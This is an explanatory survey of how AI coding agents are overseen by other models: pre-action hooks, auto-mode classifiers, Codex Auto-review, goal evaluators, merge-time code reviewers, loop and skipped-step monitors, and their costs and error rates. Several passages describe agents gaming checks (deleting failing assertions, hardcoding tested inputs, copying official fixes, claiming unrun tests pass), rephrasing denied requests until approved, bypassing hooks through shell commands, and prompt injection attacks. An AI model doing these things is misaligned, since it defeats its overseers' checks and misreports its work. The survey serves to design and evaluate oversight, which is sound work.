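# Cheap models that check expensive ones, and debate between models, as oversight of AI agents

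## Why models are used to check other models

Developers increasingly use one AI model to check another's work. The practice takes two main forms. In one, a small, cheap model reads a larger model's work and reports faults. In the other, strong models debate an answer, often with a weaker model or a person as the judge. Developers use both because AI systems now produce more work, especially code, than the people responsible for it can read.

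### Agents and their transcripts

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task with tools. It opens files, runs commands or searches the web, and after each result it chooses the next step. The model itself produces only text. An ordinary program called the harness runs the tool calls, passes the results back to the model and ends the run when the model gives a final answer. The transcript records every message, tool call and result from the run.

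Jyu, Liu and Jabbarvand (2026), in *Graphectory Viewer*, follow one short run in which an agent fixes a bug in astropy, a Python library for astronomers. The agent was a DeepSeek model running in a harness called SWE-agent. It first wrote a small script that reproduced the bug. It took a few steps to find the cause, changed the code, and ran the script again to see whether the bug was gone. Then it cleaned up and submitted the change.

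Many sessions are much longer. *TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) collected 4,265 sessions from 43 developers who used the coding agents Claude Code and Codex. The median session had 25 tool calls and the mean was 101, while 1% of sessions had more than 1,400. The logs include the user's messages, the model's visible output, and every tool call with its result. They include the model's reasoning only in encrypted form, so readers can see what the agent did but not the reasoning behind it.

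As raw text this is a great deal to read. Across 3,973 runs, Jyu and colleagues found an average of 35,664 lines and about three million characters per transcript, though the averages for different pairings of model and harness ranged from 2,004 lines to 144,587. They also gave five people a plain-text viewer, a set of 25 transcripts and ten minutes to find five things, such as a run in which the agent repeated one command at least 20 times. The participants got 2 of 25 answers right. With a viewer that drew each run as a graph they got 21. The study was tiny, everyone used the text viewer first, and the tasks suited a visual tool, so the size of the improvement means little. The poor result with raw text is easier to believe. (A few lines of code would count repeated commands without error. A check of that kind, which ordinary code performs and which gives the same answer every time, is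 a deterministic check.)

The number of runs is also growing. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, reports that its model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May, and that the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic thinks the second figure overstates the productivity gain. It expects human review to become the bottleneck if people cannot read code as fast as Claude writes it.

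Public projects show signs of this too. In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) counted the comments that human reviewers left per thousand lines of code in open-source AI projects. Between early 2024 and mid-2026, the rate fell to 36% of its starting level for changes with traces of AI use, and to 46% for the rest. Over the same period, the amount of code submitted by the median regular contributor almost tripled. The drop in comment rate is consistent with reviewers writing roughly as many comments as before, spread over far more code.

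### Worker, checker, critic and judge

In the astropy run, the DeepSeek model is the worker, the model whose output somebody wants to check. A checker is a model that reads the worker's output, and perhaps the transcript, and returns a verdict or a comment. Jyu and colleagues report that the agent tested its change only with a script it had written itself. A checker could flag this, and the harness could then block the change until the agent ran the project's own tests.

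A critic looks for faults and reports them for someone else to weigh. For example, it might report that a change fixes the case in the bug report but breaks a related one. A judge decides whether the fix is right, or which of two arguing models has the better argument. In an open-source project, the final judge is usually a maintainer, who has the authority to merge changes, but a model can take that role. One model can also fill several roles, as when a checker lists faults as a critic and then gives a verdict as a judge.

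### Is judging easier than producing?

Using a cheaper model as a checker makes sense if it takes less skill or effort to recognise a good answer than to produce one. Researchers call this difference the generator-verifier gap. Wei's 2025 essay *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* uses the standard example of a sudoku, which takes a long time to solve but almost no time to check. Wei also lists tasks where the gap disappears or reverses. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work as adding them, and checking every statement in an essay can take longer than writing it.

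Bug fixing is a less clear example, because checking a fix is not always easier than writing it. Wei notes that anyone can check a program quickly with a good set of tests. Without tests, understanding somebody else's code well enough to confirm that it works can take as long as writing it. The difference in effort between checking and writing therefore depends on what the checker has available, and whether a particular small model can check a particular large one has to be tested.

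The evidence so far only partly supports the claim. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, separate three kinds of gap: factual (recognising a name against recalling it), computational (checking a solution against finding it) and aesthetic (recognising good prose against writing it). A bug fix involves at least the last two, since it has to work and a maintainer has to want it. Their experiments concern the factual gap. They trained eight open models on invented facts and found that the models could recognise a new fact before they could recall it, which fits the claim. But when they then changed a fact, the models gave the new answer and still accepted the old one. A checker that had learned the old version of a programming library and then the new one might similarly pass code written for either.

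Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, had 15 models judge one another's answers to problems in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning. Models that solved more problems were generally better judges, although the extra ability helped little on easy problems. Strong models' mistakes were also harder to catch than weak models' mistakes, which is a problem when a weak model checks a strong one.

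In *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) varied how much computation a code-reviewing model could use. They argue that writing a correct change often takes a broad search, while showing that a change is wrong may take a single well-chosen test. Even with a small fraction of the computation available to the code-writing model, the reviewer found a large share of the serious bugs in their test set. As the reviewer's computation decreased, its performance fell faster on model-written code than on human-written code. The test set contained only bugs that people had already confirmed, so bugs that everyone had missed could not lower the reviewer's score.

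Being good at judging answers does not make a model good at setting the standard for them. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) finds that models asked to list every acceptable answer to a question leave some out, with no sign that the list is incomplete. This matters wherever a model writes the tests or marking scheme that another model must satisfy.

### Counting a checker's errors

Suppose a checker reads 100 bug fixes, of which 20 are bad. The counts here are invented.

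| | Checker flags it | Checker passes it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad fixes | 15 | 5 | 20 |
| Good fixes | 8 | 72 | 80 |

The detection rate is the share of bad outputs that the checker flags, here 15 of 20, or 75%. Many papers call it recall. The false alarm rate is the share of good outputs that it wrongly flags, 8 of 80, or 10%. Precision is the share of flags that are right: 15 of 23, or 65%. (Zhou and colleagues treat correct answers as the positive class, so their "true negative rate" is the detection rate.)

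Plain accuracy is 87%, but a checker that passed everything would reach 80%. Macro-F1 gives less credit for passing everything. It is the average of the F1 scores for the two verdicts, "wrong" and "right", where F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. In the table, F1 is 0.70 for "wrong" and 0.92 for "right", so macro-F1 is 0.81. The checker that passes everything gets 0.44, because its F1 for "wrong" is zero.

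Precision depends heavily on how common bad work is. If the same checker reviews 1,000 fixes that include the same 20 bad ones, it still flags 15 of them but also flags 98 good fixes, and precision drops to 13%.

Whether that is tolerable depends on whether the comments save more than they waste, which Trębacz and colleagues weigh with a formula. If p is the chance that a comment is right, S the loss it prevents when it is, V the effort of looking into it and F the damage from a false alarm, then the comment is worth making when p × S − V − (1 − p) × F is above zero. This means p has to exceed (V + F) / (S + F). If a bug would take up five hours, looking into a comment half an hour and a false alarm another half hour, the threshold is 18%. The checker in the table is well above that, but the same checker falls short of it among 1,000 mostly good fixes. OpenAI accepted a somewhat lower detection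 rate in return for precision, reasoning that developers bypass a noisy tool. Looking into a comment can also take longer than half an hour. In a talk with the same title as the paper, Trębacz recalled comments that looked wrong at first but turned out to be right after an hour's digging.

### Honest mistakes and outputs shaped to pass

The table treats all bad fixes alike, but they can be bad for different reasons, and some are honest mistakes. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, asked four maintainers of open-source projects to review 296 AI-written changes as if deciding whether to merge them. According to The Decoder's summary, the maintainers would have rejected about half of the changes that had passed the automated tests. They could reject a change for failing at its main purpose, breaking other code or falling short on quality. Maintainers are not a perfect standard,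 since they accepted only 68% of a set of human-written changes that the projects had merged. METR scaled its scores to that baseline.

Other outputs pass a check because some part of the run was aimed at passing it. Developers train coding agents largely by rewarding them when hidden tests pass, however the agents achieve this. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) reports that on hard problems, leading models tend to obtain the answer instead of deriving it. Researchers call this reward hacking. *Truthgate* (2026) describes an earlier benchmark, ImpossibleBench, whose tasks no honest solution can pass. Leading models often passed them anyway, for example by changing the tests or writing code that handled only the tested cases.

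*FrogNano* (2026) describes such behaviour in enough detail to apply it to the astropy bug. The agent could delete the failing assertion, write a fix that works only for the exact input in the bug report, or copy the project's official fix from a later entry in the version history. It could also claim that the tests pass when the transcript contains no passing run. *FrogNano* records this last behaviour but does not count it as reward hacking.

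When an agent copies a fix, the code may be flawless. The fault is in how the agent got it, which only the transcript shows. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) distinguishes an ordinary false pass, which comes from incomplete or misaligned tests, from reward hacking, which depends on how the agent got past them.

*Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026) sets three requirements for a checker: its approvals must track the truth, checking must take far fewer resources than producing the answer, and a model trained against it must not be able to learn to win approval for false claims. According to the paper, only formal settings, such as proof checking, program execution and the rules of games, meet all three, while human raters and model judges fail the third under enough pressure. Including program execution is generous, because the computer runs tests faithfully but a coding agent's changes may pass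 them without fixing the bug. A detection rate measured on honest mistakes therefore probably overstates how well a checker will perform once worker models have trained against it.

### Scalable oversight and code review

Much of the research behind these arrangements is called scalable oversight, a term whose meaning has changed. According to Bodkin and colleagues, in 2016 it meant making good use of limited human supervision in training. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) defined it as the problem of overseeing AI that may be better than its overseers at most of the skills a task requires. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, 2025) defines it as the process by which weaker AI systems supervise stronger ones. Bodkin and colleagues argue that the older problem has arrived first, because the volume of AI output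 is in danger of overwhelming reviewers well before the output becomes too difficult for experts to judge.

Bowman and colleagues also ran an early test of the idea, using a design called sandwiching. Researchers pick a task on which a model knows more than ordinary people but is less reliable than experts, then test whether ordinary people can use the model to get good answers. The participants answered specialised exam questions, and questions about a long story that they had five minutes to consult. Alone, they got 57% of the exam questions and 49% of the story questions right. The model at its best got 66% and 67%. People who could chat with the model got 75% and 77%, still well short of the 90% and 94% estimated for experts.

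The design favored a positive result, since participants learned the correct answer after each question and the researchers dropped one person, who had beaten the model unaided, from each group of five. Some participants also believed confident falsehoods from the model. On the exam questions, the participants' combined vote was right 81% of the time when its confidence was 99%, the highest level. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that other studies of people working with AI found that the benefit depends heavily on the task. Bowman and colleagues regarded plain conversation as a baseline for more elaborate methods, including debate, proposed in 2018, in which two models argue before a human judge.

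The other source is ordinary code review. Programmers have long read each other's changes before merging them, and Trębacz argues that a model reviewer is easy to introduce because developers already use and trust that routine. At Anthropic, a Claude reviewer now reads proposed changes before they merge. When the company ran it on past changes, it found that the reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on claude.ai.

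Trębacz has also seen developers start to rely on the model's review for verification. Bodkin and colleagues object more fundamentally that code review was also how people came to understand each other's code, and that no one gains this understanding when a model approves a change.

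## Where a checking model sits in an agent's work

A harness can call a checker at four points in a run like the astropy fix: before a tool call runs, after it runs, when the agent says it has finished, and when somebody is about to merge the change. An early check can stop a harmful command but covers little of the work, while a late check can cover the whole change but comes after the agent has spent the time and money. Most of what follows is about Claude Code and Codex, because Anthropic and OpenAI describe their checks in some detail, so we will assume the astropy agent runs in one of those instead of SWE-agent.

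### Before a tool call runs

Claude Code lets users attach checks to a run through hooks, which are short programs, or prompts for a model, that the harness runs whenever a particular event occurs. Anthropic's *Hooks reference* describes a case that could arise when the astropy agent cleans up after itself. The agent asks to run a shell command that deletes a folder. Before running it, Claude Code sends the name of the tool and the full command to a script. The script searches the command for `rm -rf`, which deletes whole folders without asking for confirmation. If it finds that text, it returns "deny" with a reason, and Claude Code cancels the call and shows the agent the reason. If the script finds nothing, it returns nothing, and the normal permission rules still apply to the call.

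This check is deterministic and uses no model tokens, but it is easy to get around. Anthropic's *Automate actions with hooks* warns that a hook which blocks the editing tool from touching a protected file does not stop the agent from changing that file with a shell command. For decisions that need judgement, the user can replace the script with a prompt. Claude Code sends the prompt and the call's details to a Claude model, which returns yes or no with a reason. A "no" cancels the call. By default, it also ends the agent's turn and shows the user a warning, but the user can have the reason sent to the agent instead so that it tries something else.

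Both companies also supply a ready-made model check at this point, largely because people are bad at checking. Claude Code users approve 97% of the permission prompts they see, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). In auto mode, a classifier reads each tool call instead and blocks calls that look irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. The agent then usually finds a safer route or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code returns to asking the user for approval.

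Anthropic compared human approval with auto mode in an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers were not working on their own code and had little to lose, so the human figure is probably too low for a developer guarding a production database. Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This decline is more informative than the overall rate, since all the testers had equally little at stake. The announcement doesn't include a false alarm rate, though one customer, Gusto, sees a denial in about 10% of its sessions. Anthropic says the classifier adds a small token cost per tool call, which most subscribers are no longer charged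 for. It doesn't name the classifier's model in the announcement, so the model's size is unclear.

OpenAI's version, Auto-review, checks far fewer actions. Codex normally works in a sandbox, a restricted environment where it can read files, edit one project and run local commands. Nearly all of the astropy run could happen inside it. To download a missing package, the agent would have to ask to leave the sandbox, and a second Codex agent would approve or deny the request based on what the user asked for, the security policy and the likely effect. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the proportions with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's own use. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox. The other 720 would each have interrupted someone under manual approval. Auto-review approved 713 of them and denied 7. After four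 of the denials Codex found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped and asked the user.

A denial comes with an explanation, which the worker can use to plan a different approach but could also use to rephrase the same request until it is approved. OpenAI monitors for such rephrasing, and the harness ends the run after repeated denials.

The 99% approval rate measures convenience, since a checker that approved everything would score 100%. OpenAI measured it on actions that users had approved, so the false alarm rate is about 0.9% if the users were always right. Users may approve permission prompts carelessly, however, so some of those denials may have been correct. OpenAI had to construct dangerous cases to measure the detection rate, because its own traffic contains so few. Auto-review denied 90.3% of the cases in which an overeager agent moved data, weakened security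 or did something irreversible. It denied 99.3% of the main prompt injection cases, in which text hidden in a file or web page is meant to take control of the agent. Trębacz and colleagues add that testers found ways to mislead Auto-review, and that it offers little protection against a worker that hides its intentions. Such a worker could make a harmful request look routine or do the harm inside the sandbox.

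For this checker, OpenAI uses GPT-5.4 Thinking at low reasoning effort, which saves money by having a capable model think less rather than by using an especially small one. In OpenAI's tests, more powerful models were better at recognising risk and working out what the user wanted.

Anthropic commissioned the only outside comparison of the two systems from Trajectory Labs, which ran 72 prompt injection scenarios ten times each. The attacks succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol 19% of the time when Codex had full access and just under 6% of the time with Auto-review on. None succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. But only 0.09% succeeded against recent Claude models with the permission checks switched off, so nearly all of their resistance came from the worker, and the test provides little evidence of how good Claude Code's checker is. OpenAI has updated Auto-review since the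 test.

### After a step

Claude Code can run another set of hooks after a tool call succeeds. These hooks can't prevent the action, but they can alert the agent to a problem before it does more work based on the mistake. In the astropy run, a sensible time to run them is just after the agent edits the library's code. A script could reformat the file to the project's style, or a model could check whether the edit follows the project's conventions. If the model answers "no", Claude Code ends the turn with a warning or, if the user prefers, passes the reason to the agent and lets it continue. Loop detectors also work at this point, since they compare each step with earlier ones.

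A prompt hook makes a single call to a model, which sees only the data that comes with the event. Anthropic recommends it when that data is enough for a decision. When the answer depends on the state of the code, the user can choose an agent hook, which starts a second agent that reads files and runs commands before it returns a verdict. By default, the second agent gets 60 seconds and up to 50 rounds of tool use. In a session with 101 tool calls, the mean in TraceLab, an agent hook that ran on every call and used its full minute would add more than an hour and a half of waiting.

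Users therefore limit when the hooks run, for instance to only after the editing tools. The hooks then miss files that the agent writes with shell commands, which is the gap described in the previous section. Anthropic suggests that users who must see every change scan the whole working folder once per turn.

A check after a step can also look at what the tool returned. When Claude Code fetches a web page or reads a file, an automated probe on Anthropic's servers scans the content for attempts to hijack the agent. If it finds something suspicious, the agent gets a warning along with the content. The harness doesn't block the content, so the agent has to decide how to treat the warning.

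### When the agent says it is finished

The astropy agent stopped once its own script ran cleanly. With Claude Code's `/goal` command, the user can set a stop condition and leave the decision to another model. For this bug the condition might be that the project's tests for the affected module pass and that no test file has changed. Anthropic's *Keep Claude working toward a goal* explains the procedure. Each time the agent ends a turn, which may contain dozens of tool calls, Claude Code sends the condition and the conversation so far to a small model. This evaluator returns one of three verdicts with a short reason:

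- "Met" clears the goal and returns control to the user.
- "Not yet met" starts another turn, and the agent takes the reason as guidance.
- "Impossible" clears the goal and records a failure.

The evaluator would return "not yet met" for the astropy agent, because the conversation contains no run of the project's tests. Reaching that verdict would not require understanding the bug. By default the evaluator is Claude Haiku, Anthropic's small, fast model, so here the checker is smaller than the worker unless the user has also chosen Haiku for the work. Anthropic says the evaluator's token cost is typically negligible next to the worker's.

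The evaluator costs little, but it runs no commands and opens no files, so it can judge only what the agent has brought into the conversation. Anthropic advises users to write conditions that the agent's output can show have been met, such as a test command that exits without an error, and to name anything that must stay unchanged. If the condition doesn't rule out changes to the test files, an agent could delete the failing assertion and then show the evaluator a passing test run.

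An evaluator that never judges the condition met could keep an agent going indefinitely. If the agent responds to the evaluator for several turns in a row without using a tool, Claude Code stops the loop and returns control to the user. Users can also write a limit into the condition, such as stopping after 20 turns, but the evaluator also relies on the conversation to judge whether that limit has been reached.

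`/goal` is implemented as a hook that runs when the agent tries to stop, and users can write their own hooks. An agent hook can run the tests itself at that point instead of relying on the worker's account. Anthropic still calls agent hooks experimental and recommends scripts for production work. A script is enough for the astropy bug because it can run the tests and block the agent from stopping until they pass. A model is more useful for conditions that no test covers, such as whether the code meets every requirement in a design document.

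### Before the change is merged

The last check comes after the agent submits its change, when a maintainer has to decide whether to accept it. A model can critique the code at this stage. OpenAI presented one such model, CriticGPT, in June 2024. Trębacz and colleagues, who built OpenAI's current code reviewer, credit CriticGPT with shaping their methods but describe it as designed for simpler tasks and unsuitable for deployment.

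Most early attempts at automatic review showed the model only the diff (the lines a change adds and removes), perhaps with a little surrounding code. That is fast, but a diff can look correct even if other code in the library depends on the old behaviour. GPT-5 found many serious problems but also raised many false alarms when OpenAI gave it only the diff. With access to the whole repository and the ability to run code, it caught more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms. Training the model specifically for review improved the results further. In the astropy case, such a reviewer could search for other code that calls the changed function and run the tests that the agent skipped.

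OpenAI's preference for precision over recall, which follows from the cost formula in the previous section, also affects which correct comments the reviewer should make. Pointing out a typo in a private research notebook may waste more attention than it saves. Teams can use written instructions to set how much the reviewer reports, from only the most certain and critical faults to everything. When OpenAI trains models to write code, it prefers recall instead, because automated checks should catch as many mistakes as possible and false alarms matter less when no developer has to read them. OpenAI therefore treats the deployed reviewer as a separate training task. Trębacz and colleagues warn that if the same checker were used for both, the code-writing model might learn to pass its checks with overcautious or stylised code that is harder to review.

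Developers seem to take the reviewer seriously. They change their code after about 53% of its comments on human-written changes, and after 46% on changes Codex wrote entirely. Outside OpenAI, it was reviewing more than 100,000 changes a day by October 2025, and over 80% of reactions to its comments were positive. These figures don't measure precision. A developer can ignore a correct comment, or accept a doubtful one because Codex will make the edit. Trębacz and colleagues also report that fewer merged changes later needed a bug fix, which would be better evidence, but they give no numbers.

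This reviewer is the same underlying model as the worker, given a different task, so it is no smaller. OpenAI watches for signs that the model is learning to evade its own review, mainly by comparing how often the reviewer finds something worth acting on in Codex's changes and in people's. The rate is lower for Codex, though OpenAI considers the two similar. The difference could mean that the reviewer is weaker on its own model's code, or only that people care less about code they did not write.

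Unlike OpenAI, Anthropic chose a setting with very high recall. Cat Wu, who leads product for Claude Code, told an audience at an O'Reilly event that the company chose it after plotting the number of bugs found against the number of agents reviewing. Wu reasoned that a team that really depends on automatic review will want the most thorough one available. Five to ten agents examine the change at once, each with a slightly different task. Anthropic's *Code Review* describes a further step that tests each suspected bug against what the code does and discards the false ones. The remaining bugs appear as comments on the relevant lines, ranked by severity. Anthropic in effect uses extra computation to gain precision, whereas OpenAI gains it by accepting that its reviewer will miss some bugs. A review takes 20 minutes on average and costs $15 to $25.

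Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (2026) reports that 16% of the company's code changes received substantive review comments before it adopted the system, and 54% did afterwards. Among changes of more than 1,000 lines, 84% got at least one finding, and the average was 7.5 findings. Engineers marked fewer than 1% of findings as incorrect, but this understates the error rate because it leaves out any wrong findings that engineers ignored without marking. Still, the system flagged a one-line change that would have broken login for a live service. Changes of that kind usually get a quick approval, and the engineer said afterwards that they would not have caught the problem.

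The product never approves or blocks a merge. It always reports a neutral result, even when it finds a serious bug or fails to finish. A team that wants to block merges can have its own build system read the number of findings at each severity and refuse the merge if any are marked "Important". The build system then enforces the verdict in place of the harness.

The Claude Code team has gone further with its own code, as Wu and a colleague, Thariq Shihipar, explained in *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team* (Willison, 2026). The automatic reviewer reads every change. A named engineer must also approve changes to the core of the product and to sensitive parts such as the system prompt, but Claude's review is increasingly the only one for the outer layers. This is a quick shift, since the company was still describing approval as a human decision in March, although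 Wu said the team had spent more than six months preparing for it. People reviewed everything at first, and the team dropped human review for particular files once the automatic reviewer was catching 100% of the issues there. After an incident, the team works out how the reviewer should have caught the change responsible, and adds that change to a test set that later versions of the reviewer must pass.

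Like OpenAI's test of its own reviewer, the 100% covers only issues that somebody found. Once people stop reading a file, they will discover any others only through incidents. The named engineers and the growing test set limit the damage but do not remove this problem. The checker is probably about as capable as the worker here too, since Wu told Willison that the team switches to each new frontier model once it does better on the tests.

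### What it costs to check every step

Among these systems, only the `/goal` evaluator is clearly a small model checking a larger one. Current prices can help show when that saves money. Suppose the astropy agent took 100 steps, close to the TraceLab mean, and each step added 1,500 tokens to the transcript, for a total of 150,000. (A token is about three-quarters of an English word.) A small model reads the transcript after every step and returns a 100-token verdict each time. The alternative is a large model that reads once, and sees only the final change.

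For the small model, take Claude Haiku 4.5, which costs $1 per million tokens read and $5 per million written, according to Anthropic's *Pricing*. The model keeps no memory between calls, so at step 50 the harness has to send all 50 steps again. Over the whole run Haiku reads

1,500 × (1 + 2 + … + 100) = 7,575,000 tokens,

which costs about $7.58, and its verdicts add five cents. Nearly all of that is text it has read before, and caching makes such text cheaper. Storing new text costs $1.25 per million tokens and rereading it costs $0.10, which brings the total down to $0.98. The cheapest kind of cache lasts only five minutes, so a slow test suite between steps can push the price back up.

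If the large model is Claude Fable 5.2, a review that reads 20,000 tokens of changed and surrounding code and writes 2,000 tokens of reasoning and comments costs $0.24. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists the price as $8 per million tokens read and $40 per million written.

| Checker and what it reads | Tokens read | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5, whole transcript after every step, no caching | 7,575,000 | $7.63 |
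| Haiku 4.5, the same with caching | 7,575,000 | $0.98 |
| Haiku 4.5, only the newest step each time | 150,000 | $0.20 |
| Haiku 4.5, whole transcript at the end of five equal turns, no caching | 450,000 | $0.45 |
| Fable 5.2, whole transcript after every step, with caching | 7,575,000 | $3.39 |
| Fable 5.2, final change only | 20,000 | $0.24 |

Having the large model read the transcript once costs about a quarter as much as having the small model read it after every step, even with caching. The small model costs less if it reads only the newest step, but then it cannot detect that the agent has tried the same thing before. Reading at the end of each turn, as the `/goal` evaluator does, is a compromise.

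Caching also narrows the price gap between the models. Fable's ordinary reading price is eight times Haiku's, but its price for rereading cached text, $0.20 per million tokens, is only twice Haiku's. Checking every step with Fable would therefore cost about three and a half times as much as with Haiku, assuming the usual 25% surcharge for storing text. A team might well pay that for a better judge. OpenAI has listed GPT-6 Luna, another small model, at a tenth of Haiku's prices, which would widen the gap again and bring the cost of checking every step with caching down to about ten cents.

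The 24-cent figure holds only if the large model reads the change and nothing else. Anthropic's reviews cost $15 to $25 because several agents explore the repository and verify what they find. A merge review can wait for cheaper processing. Anthropic halves its prices for work submitted in batches, and OpenAI takes 30% to 40% off requests that can wait a few hours. A check that holds up the agent's next step cannot use either discount. It also slows the run. At two seconds each, 100 such checks would add more than three minutes.

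The two checkers also catch different problems. Haiku, which has the transcript, could catch the agent copying the official fix, while Fable is more likely to find that the fix breaks a related case. A team could afford both on every change at these prices, but at $20 a review it has a reason to choose which changes get the expensive one.

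## Catching loops, skipped steps and broken conventions

A checker that reads a transcript step by step needs definite things to look for, such as loops, skipped steps and broken conventions. These appear in the agent's actions, so the checker can often find them without understanding the bug. Ordinary code can do much of this checking through the hooks described in the previous section. Judging whether a repeated or missing step matters is harder, and researchers disagree about how much of that judgment to leave to a model.

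### Loops

An agent is in a loop when it returns to an action it has already taken and nothing has changed that could make the result different. Suppose the astropy agent wants to change one line of a file:

1. Replace `if unit == None` with `if unit is None` in `table.py`. Result: error, text not found.
2. Make the same replacement. Result: error, text not found.
3. View lines 40 to 60 of `table.py`. Result: the line reads `if self.unit == None`.
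4. Make the same replacement. Result: error, text not found.

An agent that runs a test, edits the code and runs the test again is not in a loop, because the code changed between the two runs.

*Process-Centric Analysis of Agentic Software Systems* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) finds loops by turning the transcript into a graph called a Graphectory. Each distinct action (a command with its particular arguments) becomes one node, and an arrow runs from each action to the next. The transcript above has four steps but only two nodes. Its second step adds an arrow from the replacement to itself, and its fourth adds an arrow from the view back to the replacement. Code can then find the loops by looking for arrows that return to an earlier node.

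Liu and colleagues analysed 4,000 runs this way in under four minutes. The runs covered the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, using two harnesses with four models each. The SWE-bench benchmarks use real bug reports from open-source projects, with tests that check whether a fix works. In one run, a small open model called Devstral tried to replace text in the same file 183 times, until it reached its spending limit.

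Few cases are that clear. When the researchers checked a sample by hand, none of the suspicious patterns their code had found in the testing phase was a real inefficiency. Claude Sonnet 4 also solved more tasks than the weaker models, yet it showed more of the patterns that are supposed to indicate wasted searching.

In *TokenEconomizer*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) found the same problem with a newer worker, Claude Opus 4.8, on 60 tasks. They counted a run as repeating itself if it hit the same error twice, ignoring differences in numbers, memory addresses and file paths in the error message. Nine of the 10 failed runs did this, but so did 36 of the 50 successful ones. Using a repeated error as a test for failure would therefore catch 90% of failed runs but also flag 72% of successful ones, and only 20% of the flagged runs would be failures.

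Another approach is to learn an agent's normal behaviour from past runs. Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues (2026), in *Automata from Agent Traces*, reduce every step to a type, such as search, edit or execute. They then build a state machine with one state for each type of step and an arrow wherever one type followed another in past runs. The machine for SWE-agent has 25 states, and building one takes a fraction of a second. Because a state records only the latest type of step, the machine can't distinguish a productive cycle of editing and testing from a fruitless one. The monitor built on it therefore relies mainly on how much a run cycles, and flags runs above a threshold.

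On SWE-agent runs this monitor caught 95.5% of failures with a precision of 85.9%, and on average it flagged a run 32% of the way through. However, 84.3% of the runs failed. Out of 1,000 such runs, the monitor would flag 805 of the 843 failures and about 132 of the 157 successes, a false alarm rate of 84%. A harness that stopped every flagged run would save about two-thirds of the work on each but lose five out of six successes. Cho and colleagues acknowledge that flagging every run gives a slightly better F1 score, 0.914 against 0.904. A stricter threshold should flag fewer successful runs but miss more failures.

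The state machine may be more useful for ranking runs. Its features from the first quarter of each run ranked a failing run above a successful one about 66% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. With the whole transcript, a trained classifier reached 80% for SWE-agent and 94% for a set of customer-service tasks. That could help someone choose which finished runs to read first. The patterns also seem to depend more on the tools and tasks than on the model, since a single machine built from four models' customer-service runs could reproduce each model's runs. However, the accuracy of failure predictors fell from 88% to 79% on average when they were trained on one model and tested on another.

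### Skipped steps

An agent skips a step when its plan requires a phase of work that the transcript doesn't contain, or contains only in the wrong order. SWE-agent's instructions tell the agent to find the relevant code, reproduce the bug, edit the source and run something to confirm the fix. Here is a run that leaves out the last part:

1. Search the repository for `read_table`.
2. View `table.py`.
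3. Edit `table.py`.
4. Submit the change.

Liu and colleagues label each action by phase, as localisation (L), patching (P) or validation (V). Submitting belongs to no phase, so this run becomes LLP, but the plan calls for L, then P, then V. An agent may return to an earlier phase, as in LPLPV, but a run breaks the plan if it starts with P or never reaches V.

The same command can belong to different phases, so the labelling code also considers which file the agent touched and whether it had already patched anything:

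| Action | Before any patch | After a patch |
|---|---|---|
| Read or search a source file | Localisation | Localisation |
| Read or search a test file | Localisation | Validation |
| Create or edit a source file | Patching | Patching |
| Create or edit a test file | Localisation | Validation |
| Run Python or pytest (a testing tool) | Localisation | Validation |

These labels record the type of action but not its result, so an agent could satisfy the plan by opening a test file after its edit, or by running a script that crashes. The original astropy agent, which reran only its own script, would also pass. A team that wants the agent to run the project's own tests needs a stricter rule, such as requiring a named test command to pass after the last edit.

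A missing step also doesn't mean the fix is wrong. On one Django bug, DeepSeek-V3 submitted its change without running anything, and the change was correct. A skipped test is a reason to run that test before trusting the result, and a harness can do this with little compute.

*Online Monitoring and Corrective Steering of Programming Agents* (Liu, Dehghan and colleagues, 2026) describes LivePlan, a monitor that several of the same researchers built later. LivePlan checks each proposed action before the harness runs it, and treats finding the bug and reproducing it as separate phases. Three of its rules concern skipped steps: patching before looking for the bug, finishing without a patch, and submitting without validation.

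Some models break these rules far more often than others. On Python tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark, LivePlan observed violations in 81% of DeepSeek-V3's runs and 44% of Gemini 2.5 Flash's, but in only 2% of runs by MiniMax-M2.5, a model optimised for agentic coding. If newer coding agents resemble MiniMax, they will probably rarely skip steps outright. Inadequate validation, like the astropy agent's, will then matter more, and phase labels don't detect it.

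### Broken conventions

A change breaks a convention when it violates a rule that the project has written down, even if the code works. Suppose the astropy project's instructions say that every bug fix needs a changelog entry and that code must not hide errors from the user. An agent then does this:

1. Edit `table.py` so that it catches the error and returns an empty table.
2. Run the tests for the table module. Result: all passed.
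3. Submit the change. Files changed: `table.py`.

The run contains no loop and follows the plan, but it breaks both rules. A script can detect the missing changelog entry from the list of changed files. Checking the other rule requires judgement, because catching an error is sometimes correct.

TokenEconomizer shows one way to write rules that code can check. It is mainly meant to reduce the cost of coding agents, partly by learning short facts about a repository, such as which command runs the tests, and adding them to the agent's instructions. Each fact comes with patterns that code matches against the transcript. One pattern detects whether the relevant situation arose, and others detect whether the run confirmed or contradicted the fact. A changelog check could likewise apply only if the agent changed source code, and then count a submission without a changelog edit as a violation. Without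 the first condition, a run that only answered a question about the code would count as breaking the rule.

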